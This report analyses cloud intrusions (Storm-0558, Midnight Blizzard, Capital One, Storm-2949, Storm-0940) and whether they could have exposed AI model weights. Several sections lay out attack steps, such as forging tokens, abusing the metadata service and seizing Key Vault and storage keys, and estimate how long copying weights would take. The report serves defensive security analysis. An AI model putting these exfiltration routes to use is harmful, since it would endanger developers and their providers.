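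Without an explanation of how the group obtained the key, nobody outside Microsoft can tell what else the group could have reached. The Board considered it unresolved whether the group had also obtained other keys and sensitive data. In 2023 Microsoft revoked all the consumer keys that were valid at the time, and by September 2024 it had moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware. These changes would stop many kinds of theft, but Microsoft cannot confirm that they would have stopped this one.

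### Could the key have reached model weights?

According to the public record, the group controlled one engineer's account in 2021 and one consumer signing key in 2023. With that key, it could impersonate people to any application that trusted the key. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had broken into its identity system, and there is no public evidence that the group took over the control plane or any customer's machines.

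The Board found that the key could also have opened other Microsoft cloud applications and other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft's identity service. Some accepted the key by design because they allowed personal accounts, while others accepted it by mistake because they were missing the same check as the mail systems. In July 2023, Wiz worked out which types of application would have accepted a token signed with the key, and thanked Microsoft for helping to check the technical details.

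| System | Would it have accepted a token signed with the stolen key? |
|---|---|
| Personal Outlook.com mailboxes | Yes, and the group used it |
| Business mailboxes in Exchange Online | Yes, because of the missing check, and the group used it |
| Applications that accept both personal and business accounts | Yes for personal accounts; for business accounts only if the application left out the check |
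| Applications for several organisations, without personal accounts | Only if the developer had chosen the shared key list |
| Applications limited to one organisation | No |
| Azure storage, key-management services and machines with AI chips | Nobody has published an answer |

Wiz counted SharePoint, OneDrive and Teams among the affected Microsoft services and estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable. According to CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach*, Microsoft replied that it had "not observed those outcomes in the wild". This does not contradict Wiz, which had described what the key made possible, but it is only modest reassurance because Wiz found that most application owners had no logs detailed enough to reveal a forged token.

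Azure storage matters most for weights. Microsoft was hosting OpenAI's models in 2023, so the group was attacking a company with some of the most valuable weights in the world. In the serving process described earlier, the storage and key services release weights to a machine with the right identity in the right tenant. The stolen key would have worked there only if those services accepted a token for a business tenant signed with a consumer key.

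Microsoft said that the theft did not affect its business signing keys, which makes direct access to stored weights less likely. It does not rule out such access, because the mail systems were also supposed to reject consumer keys for business accounts but failed to. Neither the Board nor Wiz examined whether the storage and key services made that check. Both described applications that people log in to, and a storage service that hands files to machines may work differently. Wiz also warned that an identity provider's signing keys can give "immediate single hop access to everything", including cloud accounts, but it was describing such keys in general, and its own analysis found that the 2016 key could open much less.

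The memory of the AI chips would have been harder still to reach, because a forged token does not by itself give access to a machine's memory. The group would have needed a service that let the impersonated user log in to the machine or change what ran on it, and the public accounts do not mention any such service accepting the key.

The attack also offered an indirect route to model weights. The group could have read staff email at any AI developer that used Exchange Online in the spring of 2023, whichever cloud held the developer's weights. That email might have contained passwords, access keys or descriptions of where the weights were. Nothing published suggests that the group targeted an AI developer, and the known victims fit its usual interest in diplomacy and policy.

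The key gave access to the email of an AI developer's staff if they used Microsoft's email service. It is unknown whether the key also gave access to model weights stored in Azure, though the evidence suggests it probably did not.

### Would anyone have noticed a theft of weights?

The State Department's success shows that a customer can catch an intruder whom the provider has missed. A developer could write a similar rule that raises an alert whenever an unfamiliar program or machine reads its stored weights. This might be easier than monitoring thousands of mailboxes, since fewer programs have a reason to open the weights. But the developer would need a log of every read, and when the provider sells the model as a managed service, only the provider has that log.

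The rule would also have to work much faster to protect model weights. The State Department noticed the group about a month after the first known access, and Microsoft needed another ten days to understand the method. Stopping an intruder after six weeks still protects emails written later, but it doesn't help once someone has copied the weights.

The intrusion also does not show whether Microsoft would notice a very large transfer. Even if each of the 60,000 State Department emails had been a megabyte, they would have totaled about 60 gigabytes, or 3% of the size of the 2-terabyte model described earlier. They were also taken over weeks, mixed in with ordinary mail traffic.

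## What the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded, and what followed

In August 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security asked the Cyber Safety Review Board to examine the Storm-0558 intrusion and, more broadly, how cloud companies check identities. Of the twelve members who worked on the review, eight represented federal bodies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, and four came from outside government. None worked for Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle. Organisations took part voluntarily, and the Board could only advise.

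In April 2024, the Board reported that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It also called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said it needed an overhaul, given how many governments and companies depend on its products. Fortune (2024) described the report as a "scathing indictment" of the company's security and transparency.

### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven grounds for its judgement of Microsoft's culture. They differ in subject and in the strength of the evidence behind them.

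| Ground | Area | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A series of avoidable errors let the intrusion succeed | Engineering | Microsoft's own account of its keys and code |
| Microsoft did not notice the loss of its signing key, and a customer raised the alarm | Detection | The State Department and Microsoft |
| Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked | Engineering | Briefings by those providers |
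| Microsoft let a compromised laptop from an acquired company onto its network in 2021 | Detection | Microsoft's own account |
| Microsoft left inaccurate public statements uncorrected for months | Candour | Dated posts and letters |
| A Russian state group reached Microsoft's email, source code and internal systems in a separate incident | Management | Microsoft's public posts; the Board did not investigate |
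| Microsoft's products are so widely used that it must meet the highest standards | Management | None needed, because this sets the standard for judging the company |

The evidence of Microsoft's engineering errors is strong because most of it came from Microsoft itself. The Board also found that Microsoft did not check whether incoming tokens matched the way its own systems generate them, and thought such a check would probably have stopped or exposed the group.

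The Board's main complaint about Microsoft's candour was the false explanation of how the group got the key, but its report includes other examples. Microsoft put off contacting the US cybersecurity agency CISA until it could confirm more details, and CISA contacted the company first. Microsoft also named the Commerce Department as a victim in a public post without warning the department. Law and contracts also caused some of the delay, by limiting what Microsoft could tell the government about victims without their consent. An AI developer whose provider suffered a break-in could face the same delays, and might learn important details from a blog post.

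The Board inferred its finding about management from the other failures. It wrote that any one of them might be understandable, but that together they pointed to a failure of organisational controls and of culture. It published no figures on Microsoft's security spending or staffing. Its clearest example was Microsoft's decision to stop replacing consumer signing keys after an outage, with no automated process ready to take over. Microsoft chose reliability over security in that case, and the Board thought the choice typical of a company that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management".

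This finding matters more for model weights than any single flaw in the mail systems. Microsoft has fixed the flaw that let a consumer key open business mail, but if the company's habits were at fault, they could also have left weaknesses in the storage and key services that protect weights. The Board did not examine those services.

### How other providers would have limited a stolen key

Google, Amazon and Oracle, which all host work for Anthropic or OpenAI, each told the Board how they protect logins.

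Google described two defences that would have hindered Storm-0558. The first is the stateful token, which has a unique identifier that Google stores in a database when it issues the token. A service can then check that Google issued it. This kind of check would have rejected the Storm-0558 tokens, because they carried a valid signature but Microsoft's identity system had never issued them. Google uses stateful tokens "as much as possible", which means some of its tokens still work without a record. It shortened the time those tokens stay valid.

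Google's other defence is to replace signing keys automatically wherever possible. The Board suggested monthly replacement as an example for the industry. If Storm-0558 took the 2016 key during its 2021 break-in, monthly replacement would have made the key useless before Microsoft's mail systems began accepting it for business accounts in 2022.

In Amazon's method, Signature Version 4, each user or program has its own secret, which it never sends. The method doesn't use a general pass.

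1. The customer's software derives a signing key from the secret. According to Amazon's public documentation, this key works only for a particular date, region and service.
2. The software uses that key to calculate a signature over the request, such as "read this file".
3. Amazon repeats the calculation and compares the results.

An attacker who intercepts the request can at most repeat it, because the signature isn't valid for any other action, and one who steals a customer's secret can act only as that customer. The Board did not discuss a central weakness in Amazon's method. To repeat the calculation, Amazon must hold the customer's secret or a key derived from it, so an intruder who controlled the system that stores these secrets could sign requests for many customers.

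Oracle requires every customer to have its own private and public key pair and to sign each request with the private key. Microsoft had a single key that could sign tokens for all consumers and, because of the flaw, for businesses too. With a separate key for each customer, the theft of one key would have exposed one organisation instead of 22. If customers keep their private keys to themselves, an intruder at Oracle would find only public keys, which cannot sign anything. The intruder could still get in by adding their own key to a customer's account, but only if they controlled the system that lists the accepted keys.

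The Board combined these methods with others into eight recommended practices. It wrote that each was already used by at least one major provider, but it did not say that any provider used all eight. The Board was considering data in general, so the last column of the table applies the practices to a harder case, in which a thief already has a current signing key and wants one developer's weights.

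| Practice | How it works | Effect on the weight thief |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded tokens | The provider checks each token against a list of those it issued | Blocks forged tokens, unless the thief can also change the list |
| Frequent automatic key replacement | A stolen key soon stops working | Little, because copying the weights can take minutes |
| Separate keys for each customer | One key opens one customer's data | None if the thief has that developer's key |
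| Bound tokens | A token works only for one request or session | Little, because the thief can forge a token for their own session |
| One shared library of checking code | Every service makes the same checks | Blocks keys of the wrong kind, but not the right one |
| Isolated key storage | Keys stay in separate, specialised systems | Makes it harder to steal the key in the first place |
| Linkable tokens | Logs connect every token that comes from one login | Helps investigators afterwards |
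| Hidden details in genuine tokens | Forged tokens lack them and raise an alarm | May expose the thief, until the thief learns to copy them |

Only recorded tokens reliably stop someone who already has the right key, but the Board acknowledged that they do not work for other companies' services that rely on the cloud provider's login system. A developer that uses Microsoft logins to control access to weights stored elsewhere would therefore not get this protection.

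The other practices still reduce risk, mostly by making a suitable key harder to get. Bound tokens would also have made the group's first break-in harder, since the group began by replaying a token captured from an engineer.

### How strong the comparison is

The Board questioned 20 organisations, ten of them companies and ten public bodies or offices. It investigated a failure at only one provider, Microsoft. Its descriptions of the defences at Google, Amazon and Oracle cite meetings with those companies, all of which compete with Microsoft. The report describes no tests of their systems.

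Customers' own software makes the signatures that Amazon and Oracle require, so any customer can see that the method exists and how it works. Outsiders can't easily check Google's token database or its schedule for replacing keys, and they can't see how well any of the three companies protects its most sensitive internal systems.

The Board also had a biased sample. It would probably have written much the same comparison if Google or Amazon had made equally serious mistakes that nobody had exploited or discovered. Microsoft runs email for much of the US government, which makes it an obvious target for spies. A successful attack on Microsoft is therefore partly a result of how often spies attack it, and does not prove that its defences are worse than those of a less frequently attacked company.

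A company that has suffered a break-in can end up with better security than one with a clean record. Google rebuilt its identity system after Operation Aurora in 2009, and the Board praised its response. The Board criticised Microsoft for not learning enough from that attack or from a 2011 theft of login secrets from the security company RSA. Microsoft's record up to 2023 may be weaker evidence about its security in 2026 if it has since responded as Google did.

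Readers also can't check all of the Board's evidence, because many footnotes say only "Anonymized". This matters less for the findings about Microsoft's errors, which rest largely on the company's own statements. The review is good evidence that Microsoft's identity security was weak in 2021–2023, and weaker evidence that a developer's weights would have been safer at Google, Amazon or Oracle. Oracle's case shows the limits of a good report on technical controls, because the conduct that Brackett criticised came only a year after the Board cited Oracle's customer keys as a good example.

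### Recommendations that affect model weights

The Board made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud providers and the US government. None mentions AI, but a few would directly help a developer that stores weights with a cloud provider.

The Board's most useful recommendation was that every access to customers' business data, including access by the provider itself, should create a log that the customer can see at no extra charge. Providers would keep the logs for at least six months. A developer could then see whether the provider's staff, or an intruder using a staff account, had opened its stored weights. This would work when the developer rents storage in its own account, but it is unclear whether the developer would count as the customer of a managed service. Six months of logs would have covered the Storm-0558 email theft, but not an intruder who stayed hidden for years.

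The Board also asked providers to log all access to signing keys, and to keep the logs while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. These logs might not have explained the theft of the 2016 key. Its certificate expired in April 2021, so the two years would have ended about six weeks before the group's first known use of the key. If the two years had run from the day Microsoft stopped accepting the key, the logs would have lasted until mid-2025. Providers would need to count from the day a key stops being accepted, since attackers can exploit it for as long as any system accepts it.

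Other recommendations would improve the public record. The Board urged providers to report suspected state attacks to the US government even when no law requires it, and to correct their mistakes promptly. It also wanted them to publish every flaw in their clouds, including those that customers don't need to fix. Microsoft and Google promised less in 2024, when they committed to publishing critical flaws.

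The Board also recommended that each year CISA ask the major providers that serve the US government which of the recommended practices they had adopted. CISA would publish the answers and name any company that refused to give them. That would have replaced a one-off comparison with a regular one and shown developers whether their hosts were improving. It isn't clear whether CISA ever published such answers.

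### What Microsoft reports about its reforms

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, five months before the Board's report. The Board knew of the programme and wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee it directly. It also recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially.

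Microsoft has reported several changes that match the Board's recommended practices. It said it keeps its signing keys in dedicated security hardware and now replaces them automatically. By November 2025, Microsoft reported that about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens ran on confidential computing, which should make it harder for an intruder who controls a machine to read the keys. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft systems, highlighted a new feature that lets customers trace every action back to a single login, which is the Board's idea of linkable tokens. Customers can check that feature in their own logs, but they have to rely on Microsoft's account of the changes to its signing systems.

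The programme as a whole has moved slowly. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, with five nearing completion and twelve showing significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) listed three that had reached their target, three nearing completion and twelve showing significant progress. The number with at least significant progress therefore rose from 17 to 18 in eight months. If the list still contains 28 objectives, the other ten had not made significant progress more than two and a half years after the programme began. Microsoft sets the objectives and decides when it has met them, so a stricter or looser definition could change these counts.

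The July 2026 update from Microsoft also gave detailed figures:

- Logins that resist phishing protect 99.97% of its pairs of users and devices.
- It has closed more than 732,000 resources to public access.
- It has shut down 1.4 million unused applications.
- It has reached 98.7% in isolating login details across security boundaries.
- It has more than 350 new detection methods, over 100 of them added that year.

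These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Microsoft did not say how many user and device pairs it has. If it had 500,000, the remaining 0.03% would be 150 pairs, and Storm-0558 needed only one engineer's account in 2021. Phishing-resistant logins would not have stopped the group, because it used captured and forged tokens.

The figure for isolating login details is more relevant to weights. It appears to measure how often a login stolen in one part of Microsoft would be useless in another, such as production systems that hold customers' data. The remaining 1.3% could matter a great deal if it included an account with broad access, but Microsoft doesn't specify in its summary what the 1.3% includes.

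Microsoft also points to the size of the effort, claiming in November 2025 that the equivalent of 35,000 engineers were working full time on security. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected an earlier claim that the programme was the largest of its kind in history, because Microsoft had kept developing its main products, whereas it had stopped during a security campaign 22 years earlier. Thurrott nevertheless thought the company seemed sincere about improving. His objection echoes the Board, which had quoted Bill Gates's 2002 instruction to staff to choose security over new features. But a pause in development would show commitment rather than results, so its absence is weak evidence that the reforms have failed.

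### What outsiders have found

Outside researchers provide one check on Microsoft's cloud. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported that Microsoft paid 562 researchers more than $20 million in a year for finding flaws, up from $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. One event focused on its cloud and AI platforms drew nearly 700 reports. The increase in payments doesn't show whether Microsoft's systems are becoming more or less secure, because more people were looking and Microsoft had widened the range of flaws it pays for.

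The rewards also suggest how much effort researchers will put in. Microsoft caps payments for cloud flaws at $100,000 each. The state attackers that RAND's SL4 is meant to stop could spend up to 100 times as much on a single operation. A reward programme can find many flaws before criminals do, but it is a poor test of whether a provider can withstand such an attacker.

FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses cloud services before federal agencies use them, examined GCC High, a separate Microsoft cloud for sensitive government work. ProPublica reported in March 2026 on an internal review from late 2024. According to excerpts in beSpacific's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"*, the reviewers said a lack of detailed security documents left them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". They also said that for years Microsoft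 had been unable to explain fully how it protects sensitive information as it moves between servers.

FedRAMP approved the service anyway. Slashdot's *Federal Cyber Experts Called Microsoft's Cloud 'a Pile of Shit'* attributed the approval to the service's already wide use across government. The approval came with a kind of "buyer beware" notice to agencies, according to the passage in Schneier on Security's *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security* (2026).

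The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had broken into GCC High or whether its protections had failed. Their doubts concern a government cloud, and the systems that hold a commercial AI model may differ. Even so, their experience suggests that developers may struggle to check their providers, since reviewers who could in principle have refused approval did not get a full explanation in years of asking. The decision to approve the service because agencies already depended on it also weakens FedRAMP approval as evidence of security. A developer that has committed to tens of billions of dollars in minimum payments to a provider may face similar pressure to accept incomplete answers.

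The Board asked for changes to FedRAMP, including new reviews of services approved long ago and special reviews after serious incidents. It also found that existing government rules did not consistently require sound handling of signing keys, so a provider could have met the rules and still had weaknesses like the one behind the 2023 intrusion.

### The end of the Board

The Trump administration dismissed all the Board's advisory members in January 2025. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that there were 15 and that they were dismissed on the president's first full day back in office. According to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, the acting head of Homeland Security wrote in a memo that the decision reflected a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The order covered several of the department's advisory committees, and Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests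 thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) listed the AI Safety and Security Board among them.

The Board was then midway through an investigation into Chinese hacking. Four Senate Democrats later asked the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, to revive the Board, MeriTalk reported. One of them was Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Barnabi, *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*). In September 2025, Greene called the Board's structure vital to US cybersecurity but thought the administration could improve on its original form (*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*).

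The Board was still empty in November 2026, when several large institutions suffered outages within days of one another. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, reported that Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide for most of a day and that Microsoft wrote its own review of the causes. Officials have not linked any of the outages to hackers. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, thought the companies' and agencies' explanations might be accurate but deserved scepticism without an independent investigation. He noted that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025.

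Microsoft corrected its false account of the key theft only under the Board's questioning, and no similar body has examined a break-in at a hyperscaler since. If the public record contains fewer serious findings about cloud providers after the loss of the Board in January 2025, that may be because fewer people with access are investigating.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that some members of Congress want to replace the Board with a panel covering both cybersecurity and AI. Such a panel could ask what a break-in at a cloud provider meant for the AI models stored there, which the 2024 review did not address. Its value as a check would depend partly on whether companies had to answer its questions. The old Board relied on companies' cooperation, and Microsoft declined to describe its discussions about correcting the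 false explanation, saying that this would reveal confidential legal advice.

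## Other intrusions at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

Storm-0558 read its victims' mail by forging tokens for Microsoft's own services. In the other well-known incidents at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, attackers entered the provider's corporate network, a product that customers run on their own servers, or one customer's tenant. Intrusions into the corporate network are evidence about how well the provider defends itself, while attacks on a customer's server or tenant are mostly evidence about the customer, although the provider's designs and default settings play a part. No published account of these incidents mentions stolen model weights.

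| Incident | What the attacker entered | Who noticed, and when | Could the same access reach a customer's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Aurora, 2009 | Google's corporate network | Google, in December 2009 | No known route |
| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–2024 | Microsoft's corporate network | Microsoft, after six or seven weeks | Yes, if a customer had emailed Microsoft a working key |
| SharePoint attacks, 2025 | Servers that customers ran themselves | Microsoft warned customers in July 2025 | Only through passwords or keys found on those servers |
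| Capital One, 2019 | A customer's tenant at Amazon | An outsider, after nearly four months | Yes |
| Storm-2949, 2026 | A customer's tenant at Microsoft | Microsoft's security software; no date published | Yes |
| Storm-0940, 2026 | Customers' Microsoft tenants, through a supplier | The supplier and a security company, in mid-October | Possibly, where the group gained high privileges |

### Operation Aurora at Google

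In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected an attack on its corporate infrastructure the previous month. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) said the attack came from China, and that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and attacked at least twenty other large companies. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the attackers began with a flaw in the web browser Internet Explorer and that the wider campaign had started in the summer of 2009. Nobody has published the date the attackers entered Google's network, so they may have been inside for days or months.

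Google believed that a main aim of the attack was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and that the attackers had failed to do so. According to the passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *A new approach to China*, Google also found that outsiders had routinely opened dozens of other Gmail accounts belonging to activists without breaching Google. Someone had presumably stolen those users' passwords or infected their computers. So Google was distinguishing attacks on itself from attacks on its customers as early as 2010.

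Google gave few details of what it had lost. In April 2010 the New York Times reported, citing a person with knowledge of the investigation, that the theft included source code for Gaia, the system that checked passwords across Google's services. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, citing current and former US officials, that the intruders had also reached a database of surveillance orders. Neither report was based on a public statement by Google, but both describe a more serious intrusion than the company's original announcement did.

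If the Gaia report is right, the attackers took the identity system's source code but not its keys. Source code alone does not give access to a system, but it can help attackers find flaws like the missing check that Storm-0558 later exploited at Microsoft. If Google is right to link that group to Aurora, the group's interest in identity systems may go back to 2009.

Google had no frontier models at the time and only a small cloud business, so the incident provides little direct evidence about the protection of weights. It is also weak evidence about Google's security in 2026, because it is old and Google has since rebuilt its identity system.

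### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. In late November 2023 it broke into Microsoft's corporate email. Microsoft (2024) described how:

1. The group used a password spray, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant that did not require a second login factor. It made few attempts and routed them through home internet connections, so they looked like ordinary logins.
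2. The account led to an old test application. Applications registered with Microsoft's identity system can hold permissions of their own, and this one still had high privileges in the corporate environment.
3. The group created more applications, and a new user account to approve them in the corporate environment.
4. It used the old application to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes.
5. The new applications logged in to Exchange Online and collected mail.

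A forgotten permission connected the test account to the email of Microsoft's leadership. Microsoft says its current rules would require a second login factor for any such tenant created today. That requirement would probably have stopped the first step of the intrusion, but Microsoft still has to find old applications with excessive rights one by one.

Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024 by reviewing logs of mailbox access, and its long study of the group helped. This was an improvement on the Storm-0558 case, in which a customer alerted Microsoft.

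#### What Microsoft disclosed, and when

On 19 January 2024 Microsoft (2024) reported that Midnight Blizzard had entered a very small percentage of corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The group had first looked for what Microsoft knew about it. Microsoft said it had no evidence that the group had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Its stock-market filing that day, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), reported no material effect on operations so far.

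Seven weeks later, Microsoft (2024) said that the group had used information from the stolen mail to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased some kinds of attack, such as password sprays, as much as tenfold from January to February. Microsoft had still found no evidence that the customer-facing systems it hosts were compromised.

This assurance was narrower than the one in January. It did not mention AI systems or cover production systems that customers never use directly, such as clusters for training models. Microsoft may have had nothing new to say about them, but the March statement gave developers with unreleased weights on its machines less reassurance than the January one.

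Microsoft's first account may have been honest, since the company published it a week after detecting the attack and the access to source code may have come later. Still, this case, the Aurora reports and Microsoft's false explanation of the 2023 key theft suggest that a provider's first statement is best treated as a minimum estimate of an intrusion's extent.

#### The US government's response

CISA issued emergency directive *ED 24-02* on 2 April 2024 and published it nine days later. According to the directive, the theft of correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies posed a "grave and unacceptable risk". Affected agencies had to replace exposed passwords and keys immediately and, by 30 April, check their login records for misuse and work out what the stolen emails contained. Microsoft agreed to give agencies details of the emails that held login secrets.

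The directive bound only civilian federal agencies, but CISA (2024) warned that the theft may have affected other organisations too. Microsoft said it was contacting customers whose secrets it found in the stolen mail, so private companies depended on Microsoft to find the relevant messages and notify them. Tenable, a security company, quoted an Associated Press report that the stolen information included passwords, certificates and authentication keys.

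#### Could the group have reached weights?

Microsoft was hosting OpenAI's models during the intrusion. The group gained access to mailboxes, some source code and some internal systems, and the public record does not describe any access to customers' machines or storage. The emailed secrets are the most plausible route to weights. An Azure storage account key gives access to everything in that account, without a login, until someone replaces the key. If an AI developer had emailed such a key to Microsoft's support staff, the group could have read any weights stored in that account without entering the production network. There is no public evidence on whether any AI developer had done so.

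Midnight Blizzard is also persistent. Microsoft disclosed at the end of 2020 that the group had viewed some of Microsoft's source code during the SolarWinds campaign, in which the group spread malicious code through a software supplier's updates. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026) reported that a subgroup had been stealing travellers' login details since early May 2026. A provider that removes such a group should expect it to return, possibly through a customer.

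### What Google and Amazon have disclosed since

Neither Google nor Amazon has a well-known counterpart to Midnight Blizzard in the years since Aurora. Their best-known recent losses through outsiders were smaller and involved suppliers. Google said in August 2025 that criminals had got into one of its corporate databases at Salesforce, a sales-software company, and taken mostly public contact details of small businesses. Amazon confirmed in November 2024 that work contact details of its employees had leaked from a property-management supplier. Neither company reported that the attackers had reached its production network. (An engineer's theft of AI secrets from Google was the work of an insider.)

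Microsoft's record looks worse than Google's or Amazon's, and part of the difference is probably real. State groups entered its corporate systems in 2021 and again in 2023, both times by exploiting basic lapses. But Microsoft's record would probably be longer even if all three companies were equally secure. Spies have more reason to attack it, and it is the only one of the three where the Cyber Safety Review Board examined a break-in. Microsoft also sells security software and publishes long accounts of attacks on its customers. US rules require listed companies to report a cyber incident to investors only if they judge it material. Microsoft filed a notice about the Midnight Blizzard intrusion before it had decided whether the intrusion was material, and another company might not have reported it.

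The absence of a known state intrusion at Amazon therefore lowers the estimated risk there only slightly.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Some Microsoft products exist in two versions, one that Microsoft hosts and one that customers install on their own servers. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in the customer-run version of SharePoint. Microsoft's hosted version was unaffected. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft says China-based hackers exploiting critical SharePoint vulnerabilities to deploy Warlock ransomware* described attacks by two Chinese state groups and by Storm-2603, a group that Microsoft thought was probably based in China and that installed ransomware. (Microsoft gives the "Storm" label to groups it has not yet fully classified.)

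The fixes Microsoft had released earlier that month only partly worked, and attackers found ways around them. The attackers also tried to steal the servers' machine keys, which SharePoint uses to check that data returning from a user's browser is genuine. Someone with those keys can forge such data and make the server run commands, even after the owner has installed the fix. Microsoft therefore told customers to replace the keys as well.

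In these attacks the intruders controlled the customer's server and any documents or passwords on it. An AI developer that ran SharePoint itself could have lost documents describing its storage, or a working key to it. If the weights were in a separate cloud tenant, the intruders would not have had direct access to them. The incident reflects badly on Microsoft's code and its first fix, but it provides almost no evidence about how Microsoft runs its data centres. If anything, it supports RAND's advice that smaller organisations should use large hosted platforms, because Microsoft's hosted customers had nothing to repair.

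Intruders can still get into the cloud through servers that customers run themselves. In August 2025 CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with a flaw in Exchange, Microsoft's mail server. An intruder with administrator rights on a customer's own Exchange server could have used it to gain privileges in that customer's cloud mail, because the two systems shared one identity.

### Capital One on Amazon

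In March 2019 a hacker copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada that Capital One, a US bank, stored with Amazon. She was a former Amazon engineer but did not use any access from her old job. According to the criminal complaint, she got in through a badly configured firewall that the bank ran on a rented machine.

Her method matters for weights because a host machine follows the same steps to load a model. A machine in Amazon's cloud can request temporary login details from an internal address called the metadata service. The hacker made the firewall request these details and pass them on to her. They gave her permission to list and read the bank's storage, and Amazon's services treated her requests as the bank's own. Capital One explained that the same access also decrypted the data, so encryption did not help.

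If an attacker tricked a machine that serves a frontier model in the same way, the storage service would release the weights just as it released the bank's records. Capital One could have given its firewall fewer rights, but a serving machine cannot work without permission to read the weights. The developer can refuse requests from outside its own network, which would have blocked the simplest version of this theft.

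Capital One learned of the theft in July 2019, nearly four months later, when someone who had seen the data mentioned online emailed the bank. The bank's logs had recorded the hacker's requests, and investigators used them afterwards, but neither the bank nor Amazon had acted on them in time.

Amazon correctly said that the hacker had exploited Capital One's configuration and not the underlying cloud, and a US regulator fined the bank $80 million. But in November 2019 Amazon introduced a new version of the metadata service that makes this kind of attack much harder, so a safer design had been possible. The theft should therefore count partly against Amazon's security record, because its design made it easy for one customer mistake to lead to a very large theft.

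### Storm-2949 on Azure

The clearest account of how a tenant intrusion could reach weights is Microsoft's May 2026 report on an attack against an unnamed organisation that used its cloud (Microsoft, 2026). The attackers, Storm-2949, tricked people and then used Azure's ordinary management functions to take the data, with almost no malicious software. Microsoft did not link them to any country.

The group started a password reset for a chosen employee and persuaded that person to approve the login prompts, probably by posing as the IT department. It could then set a new password, remove the employee's second login factor and register its own phone. The victims included IT staff and senior leaders. The group used their accounts to download thousands of files from the organisation's online folders and to look for instructions on remote access.

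Some of these employees also had high privileges in Azure, which the group used as follows:

1. It tried to enter the organisation's main web application and failed, probably because of network restrictions.
2. It turned to a Key Vault, a service that stores passwords and encryption keys. One stolen account was an owner of the vault. In four minutes the group changed the vault's access settings and read dozens of secrets, which appear to have included the login for the main application.
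3. It changed the network settings of several storage accounts to admit its own internet addresses.
4. It asked Azure's control plane for the keys to those storage accounts, and the control plane supplied them.
5. It downloaded large volumes of data with a script over several days.

If the storage accounts had contained model weights, the same steps would have copied them. The group was downloading to its own computer, perhaps over an ordinary connection. Even at 100 megabits per second, a 2-terabyte model would take less than two days to download, and a version shrunk to half a terabyte would take about 11 hours.

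The storage accounts had a rule about who could read them and a rule about which network addresses could connect, and one stolen account got around both. To make these layers independent in RAND's sense, the organisation would have had to give control of the network rule to different people with different logins.

Tight permissions stopped the group twice, although broad ones let it reach its goal. It tried to add its own password to an application but failed because the stolen account lacked permission. It also ran a script on one of the organisation's machines to request a token for the machine's identity, much as the Capital One hacker had done, but it could not read the vault because that machine had no right to do so.

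Microsoft's security software raised several alerts during the attack. Microsoft did not publish when the victim acted on them, but the downloads lasted for days. The victim could also have seen the changes to its vault and storage settings in its logs. A developer could treat any request for the keys to its weight storage as an emergency, because few people need them.

### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise credentials

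Customers may also give outside companies access to their tenants. ConnectWise, a US firm that supplies IT software, ran a service called Cloud Backup that copied customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Each customer gave a ConnectWise application lasting permission to enter its tenant for this purpose. According to the security company Huntress, cited in Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026), whoever controlled this application's credentials could, without further approval, request access to any tenant where it was installed.

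In October 2026, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the theft of those credentials to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source set of AI agents that automate security testing. ConnectWise found the intrusion in mid-October and suspended the service. ConnectWise had not said how the attackers first got the credentials, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Microsoft Ties ConnectWise Cloud Backup Supply Chain Attack to China-Linked Storm-0940* (2026).

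The reported figures measure different things, which IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) took care to separate:

| Activity | Reported scale | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password spray, 10–14 October | 327 accounts at eight organisations; over 151,000 failed logins | No successful login observed |
| Logins with ConnectWise's credentials, Microsoft's count | More than 2,250 tenants tried | Most attempts failed; privileged access at multiple organisations |
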